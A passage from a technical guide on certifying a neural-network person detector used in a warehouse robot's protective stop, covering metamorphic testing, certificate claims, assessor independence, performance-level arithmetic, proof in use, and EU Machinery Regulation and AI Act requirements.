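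The tester has to check that each relation is true. Darkening an image that is already almost black can hide the worker from any observer, and a failed test would then not indicate a fault in the network. One way to decide how strong a change may be is to use the limits that Hu and colleagues measured with human viewers, once those measurements have been repeated with warehouse images.

A metamorphic test can pass even when the network is wrong. If the network misses a worker in both the original image and the mirrored one, the two outputs agree and the test passes. A detector that never reported anyone would satisfy the first three relations. A failed metamorphic test is therefore good evidence of a fault, but a pass is weak evidence of safety, and stronger evidence only if labelled tests have shown that the network detects the people in the original images.

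The robustness properties that verifiers prove are metamorphic relations too. A verifier checks the relation for every change in a region around one image, while testing checks it for a few changes to many images. Testing takes less computation, so the team can use it to choose which images to verify. It would first run the darkening test on thousands of recorded detections, then give the verifier only those whose scores come closest to the threshold.

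## Assessing the claim and certifying the product

Once the tests are complete, an assessor has to decide which claims the robot's documents and test results support. Some of these documents are certificates for software or components the builder has bought. Two certificates can cover very different things even if both mention a neural network and SC 2.

### Three claims behind a certificate

A certificate for a product that contains a learned component can support one of three claims. The examples below are invented for the robot.

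| Claim | Example | Evidence the assessor needs |
|---|---|---|
| *Software claim*: the inference software has a systematic capability | Version 4.2 of the library calculates the output of any supported network to within a stated error (SC 2) | A specification of each operation, code reviews, tests with coverage, qualified tools, a safety manual |
| *Component claim*: the whole component has it, including its learned behaviour | The detector with these weights finds a person at 4.8 m or more in the listed conditions (SC 2) | All of the above, plus a verified data specification, label checks, the selection record, sealed tests of the converted network, and a justified substitute for each technique that does not fit |
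| *Use claim*: an assurance case supports a stated use | The protective stop is acceptably safe in the lit aisles of one warehouse, at up to 1.6 m/s | The argument, evidence for every claim in it, proof that the site meets its assumptions, and a plan for monitoring |

A software claim would remain true even if the weights were replaced with random numbers, because the library would calculate the useless network's output just as correctly. A component claim would become false, so it has to identify the weights, normally by a checksum. A use claim also depends on conditions outside the robot, and would no longer hold if the warehouse's lamps were removed.

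A reader can usually identify the claim from four parts of the certificate and its safety manual:

- **The certified item.** A library with a version number indicates a software claim. A component claim lists the weights, the converted program and the score threshold.
- **The element safety function.** "Executes neural networks" describes arithmetic. A claim about detecting people needs distances, conditions and a permitted miss rate.
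- **The standard.** A systematic capability needs a reference to IEC 61508, its edition and the route. A use claim may instead cite UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that, according to the National Academies, requires evidence and logical reasoning for each safety claim.
- **The conditions of use.** If the manual makes the user responsible for the suitability of the trained model, the certificate supports only a software claim.

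If the answer is still unclear, the builder should ask for the assessment report behind the certificate. A certificate for a company's management processes, such as the one TÜV Rheinland issued to Dongfeng, supports none of the three claims.

Assessors can support a software claim today because the library is class I. A component claim is much harder to support, since the row on AI in the 2010 edition is disputed and the draft of Edition 3 ties class II to TS 22440, which is unpublished. An assessor who signs a component claim now should record which reading of the standard the claim relies on. A use claim avoids that problem but does not give the detector a systematic capability that a machine designer could use in a SIL or PL calculation.

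Using certified parts also does not make the whole system certified. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, built a safety chain for a walking robot from a certified light curtain, emergency stop and safety controller. The stop command went to software on the robot's own computer, which is not safety-rated, so they claimed no SIL or PL for that software. They also left the robot's lidar-based obstacle stop out of the safety argument because nobody had established its performance level or its independence. The warehouse robot's assessor should check whether the processor is safety-rated too, since a certificate for the inference library does not cover an unrated graphics card.

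### Who may assess the detector

IEC 61508 sets a minimum distance between the assessor and the people who did the work. The 61508 Association reproduces the table for software assessments:

| Minimum independence | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent person | HR | HR1 | NR | NR |
| Independent department | – | HR2 | HR1 | NR |
| Independent organisation | – | – | HR2 | HR |

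An independent department is separate from the departments responsible for the work under assessment. An independent organisation is also separate in its management and other resources. HR1 and HR2 are alternatives, and under IEC 61508-1, HR2 is more appropriate if the team lacks experience with similar designs, the design is complex, or the design or technology is new. All three conditions apply to a company's first neural network in a protective stop, so the robot needs assessment by at least an independent department. A builder who uses a less independent assessor has to record the reasons.

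The National Academies also apply independence to the data. They want the verification and validation team to write its own data requirements, and a separate data management team to collect the images. The assessor should therefore ask who chose the test conditions as well as who ran the tests. If the developers chose the conditions, even an independent tester would repeat the developers' omissions.

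EU law is stricter when it requires a notified body. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, on machinery, requires such a body to be a third party and prohibits it from designing, making, selling or using the products it assesses. Its managers' and assessors' pay may not depend on the number of assessments they carry out or on the results. The body also may not provide consultancy that could conflict with its independence.

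That last rule limits how a builder can use early contact with the assessor. The builder can ask whether a review of image regions would be acceptable in place of a code walk-through, but if the notified body designs the review, it will later be assessing its own work.

### From systematic capability to PL d

Under ISO 13849-1, a performance level depends partly on calculated failure rates and partly on qualitative factors, including software quality and measures against systematic failure. The standard does not grade software by systematic capability.

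Ding and colleagues describe the calculated part. For each subsystem, the designer determines the architecture category, the mean time to dangerous failure, the share of dangerous failures that diagnostics detect, and the resistance to common-cause failures. Together these give a rate of dangerous failures per hour. In a Siemens example they cite, the emergency-stop device contributes 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour and the safety controller with its input and output modules contributes 5.00 × 10⁻⁹.

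The designer then adds the failure rates of all subsystems in the safety function. The performance level of the whole function is limited by this sum and by the lowest performance level of any subsystem. The second limit accounts for the parts that have no failure rate. An SC 2 component claim helps meet that limit because SIL 2 corresponds to PL d, so the claim shows that the detector's systematic capability is good enough for PL d. It doesn't supply a failure rate for the camera or processor.

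Suppose the robot's subsystems have these rates, of which only the controller's comes from the Siemens example:

| Subsystem | Dangerous hardware failures per hour |
|---|---|
| Cameras and processor | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Safety controller | 5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Drive and brakes | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Total | 5.05 × 10⁻⁷ |

The total is within the PL d band of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶, but it excludes the network's misses, so it would be the same for a detector that missed half the people in the aisle. If the builder has only a software claim for the library, a PL d claim for the camera subsystem is unsupported, even though the total is within the band.

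A builder who applies ISO 13849-1's own software measures does not need a systematic capability, but the assessor then has to judge whatever the builder substitutes for the code walk-through.

### Proven in use and frequent retraining

Route 2S, proof in use, looks attractive for a detector whose logic nobody can review, because it relies on how the component has performed. The difficulty is collecting enough hours for one version. If a component runs for T hours without a dangerous failure, its failure rate is below

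λ = −ln(0.05)/T ≈ 3/T

with 95% confidence. For the PL d limit of 10⁻⁶ per hour, this gives the three million hours that Braband and Schäbe calculated.

A hundred robots that each run 4,800 hours a year take a little over six years to accumulate three million hours. If the builder retrains the network every quarter, each version accumulates only 120,000 hours. Even with no failures, this shows only that the failure rate is below 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is 25 times the PL d limit and in the PL a band. To prove each quarterly version at PL d, the builder would need 2,500 robots and would complete the proof only at the end of the quarter, when the next version replaces the one tested.

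Adding up the hours of successive versions does not help, because no impact analysis can show which detections the new weights leave unchanged.

The record also has to include the failures. Maintenance staff will find a welded relay, but if the detector misses a worker who then steps aside, the miss may leave no trace. If only one miss in fifty were reported, three million hours without a reported failure would show only that the true rate is below 5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. Using a laser scanner to log every disagreement with the network would make the record far more credible.

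Proof in use suits parts that stay the same for years, such as one version of the inference library. It could also suit a network if the builder kept it unchanged and added a newer one alongside it, with either able to stop the robot. The older network's record would then keep growing, provided the warehouse did not change much.

### Whether process evidence shows anything

When the weights have no long operating history, most of the evidence for them concerns how the team produced them: data specifications, labelling policies, training logs and review records. Safety engineers disagree about how much this evidence is worth.

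Sceptics point out that in a conventional project, an assessor can compare the process with its product. If the records show that someone reviewed the distance module, the assessor can read the code and see whether the review was any good. Nobody can check a neural network's millions of weights this way. The robot's fifty candidate networks, for example, have practically identical process evidence, so an assessor cannot tell from that evidence whether the team chose one that performs badly in poor light.

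Defenders of process evidence reply that nobody has measured its effect on ordinary software either. The NASA researchers Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway made this argument in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* (2015), a report on a workshop about standards for safety-critical software. They acknowledge that software in industries such as aviation has an excellent safety record, but say that little is known about whether the standards work. They argue that relying on a standard without that knowledge is an experiment, and an unplanned one if nobody collects data. IEC 61508 is open to the same criticism, since its requirements rest on judgement and practical experience.

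This reply weakens the case for conventional software without strengthening the case for learned components. Conventional safety software at least has decades of use behind it, even if nobody can say how much of its record is due to the prescribed techniques. The reply does mean, however, that an assessor cannot fairly reject a substitute technique only because nobody has measured its effect on failures, since nobody has measured the original technique's effect either.

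Machine learning also makes some of the missing experiments affordable. Few companies would pay forty teams to write the same program, half with a coding standard and half without. The robot's team could train twenty networks on data with pairwise coverage and twenty on the same number of images without it, then compare their miss rates to measure what the technique contributes. The comparison could show a fall from 1% to 0.5%, but could not confirm a miss rate as low as PL d requires.

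The National Academies are stricter about present technology. They find that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards because their statistical assumptions discount rare events and because they cannot guarantee consistent performance in all operating conditions. They propose redesigning the components to maintain verified accuracy throughout their intended operating conditions. More documentation of the training would not meet that requirement. They also note that some assumptions, such as that known novelties represent future ones, cannot be tested before deployment.

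The IET is more willing to accept an argument. It sees a gap between AI and conventional good practice that developers have to close with alternative safety arguments, and it sets out an order of preference:

1. Apply the existing functional safety standards to every part that allows it.
2. For the rest, identify principles equivalent to those behind the standards, and justify the equivalence.
3. If that fails, restrict the AI to areas that do not affect safety.

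For the robot, the library belongs to step 1 and the weights to step 2. If the argument for the weights fails, step 3 leads to a laser scanner for the protective stop. The IET also warns that testing alone cannot demonstrate the integrity that functional safety standards require, and that there is no general agreement on what process would be enough. An assessor therefore cannot accept a complete set of documents or a good test result on its own.

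Certification bodies have not agreed on a method. TÜV Rheinland already certifies AI processes, whereas exida warns that the methods in TS 22440 may prove unsuitable. Until they do agree, the builder should get the assessor's criteria in writing, because another body may apply different ones.

### EU machinery law from January 2027

EU machinery law also determines whether the robot's builder may declare conformity on its own or must involve a notified body. Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a page by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe.

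Annex I of the regulation has two lists of products subject to special procedures. According to the European Parliament's summary, third-party assessment is compulsory for the six categories in Part A, two of which concern machine learning. Item 5 covers safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions. Item 6 covers machinery with embedded systems of this kind, if those systems have not been placed on the market separately.

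The European Union defines a safety component as a physical or digital component, including software, that fulfils a safety function and is independently placed on the market. If a camera maker sells the detector as a separate product, item 5 applies and the camera maker needs the certificate. If the robot's builder trains the network itself and sells it only inside the robot, item 6 applies.

Under item 6, the notified body assesses only the embedded system, not the entire robot, according to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026), joint recommendations that notified bodies apply as general guidance. The builder still has to show that the complete robot meets the law, including its brakes and the speed limit on which the 4.8 m stop distance depends.

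### Does a frozen network evolve?

The robot's weights do not change after sale, so it is not obvious that its behaviour is "self-evolving". The regulation's definitions do not explain the term.

Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, reads the regulation's term "self-evolving" broadly. It acknowledges that most models run with fixed parameters after deployment, but argues that the regulation addresses a system's capability and not only when it learns. On this reading, a system that learned its behaviour before sale can still count as self-evolving.

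A narrower reading, based on the wording, is that a frozen network is not self-evolving. *Control systems in the new regulation* (Boy and Juncker, 2024) treats machine learning as one of two properties that identify the products needing a notified body. If self-evolving behaviour is a separate property, a frozen network has only one of the two. The broad reading would also make "self-evolving" almost redundant, because every trained model would qualify. A passage in Annex III, quoted by IBF Solutions, also supports the narrower reading. It requires the risk assessment to include hazards foreseeable at the time of sale as an "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour. This describes changes after the sale, and the robot's network does not change after it is sold.

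The purpose of Part A favours the broad reading. The European Union lists a category of products in Part A if they carry a serious inherent risk and, for example, harmonised standards are lacking or existing risk assessment methods leave some uncertainty about a new technology. Both of these conditions fit a frozen person detector about as well as one that keeps learning.

The narrow reading fits the text better, but a builder would be taking a risk by relying on it. Official guidance has not yet settled the matter. The Commission's guide to the regulation will have a chapter on AI-based safety functions, but in October 2026 the editorial group had still not fully approved the drafts on this topic, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. The four chapters released so far cover other subjects, such as cybersecurity and vibrations. Even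 the finished guide will not be binding, according to the draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026).

On either reading, a camera maker that sells its detector separately would need a notified body. Part B of Annex I lists protective devices designed to detect people. According to the European Commission, the manufacturer of a Part B product may declare conformity itself only if it fully applies harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. EUROGIP reported in August 2026 that no such standards for AI were available under the regulation.

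The dispute matters more for a builder who trains the network in-house. On the narrow reading, a warehouse robot of this kind falls outside Annex I, and the builder may declare conformity itself. If it does so and the broad reading is correct, the robot will be on the market without a compulsory certificate. The builder should ask a notified body and the national market surveillance authority before choosing which reading to follow, and keep their answers in the technical file.

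### What the Digital Omnibus changed

Until July 2026, the robot could have fallen under two sets of rules, because the EU's AI Act has its own requirements for high-risk AI in machinery. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July, moved machinery to the part of the Act's Annex I where most of the Act's provisions do not apply directly. EUROGIP expects that manufacturers will in principle no longer need a separate conformity assessment under the AI Act, and gives a vision system that detects humans as an example.

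The European Commission must add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, data governance, documentation, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, quality management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. Until harmonised standards for AI exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers can use those published under the AI Act to obtain a presumption of conformity on these points.

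The question about frozen networks will still matter in 2028. Under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, an AI safety component is high-risk only if the product requires third-party assessment. The new requirements might therefore not apply to a robot outside Annex I either.

The robot has to comply with the Machinery Regulation's existing Annex III from 20 January 2027, because the Omnibus did not postpone that regulation. The Omnibus did make some of the guidance out of date. One 2025 sheet by the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery describes checks against the AI Act under a procedure that no longer covers machinery, so builders should not plan an assessment around it.

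An EU type-examination certificate is valid for at most five years from its date of issue. Manufacturers may obtain one early but can use it only from 20 January 2027, so a certificate issued on 1 June 2026 is unusable for almost eight months of that period. Manufacturers with a certificate under the old directive can keep using it until it expires. If the new AI requirements apply to the product, the European Commission allows a supplementary certificate that covers only those requirements.

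During those five years, the manufacturer must by law tell the notified body about any change to the approved type that may affect its conformity, and the body has to approve the change. New weights in a protective stop are such a change, so a manufacturer who retrains every quarter would need about twenty approvals over the life of one certificate.
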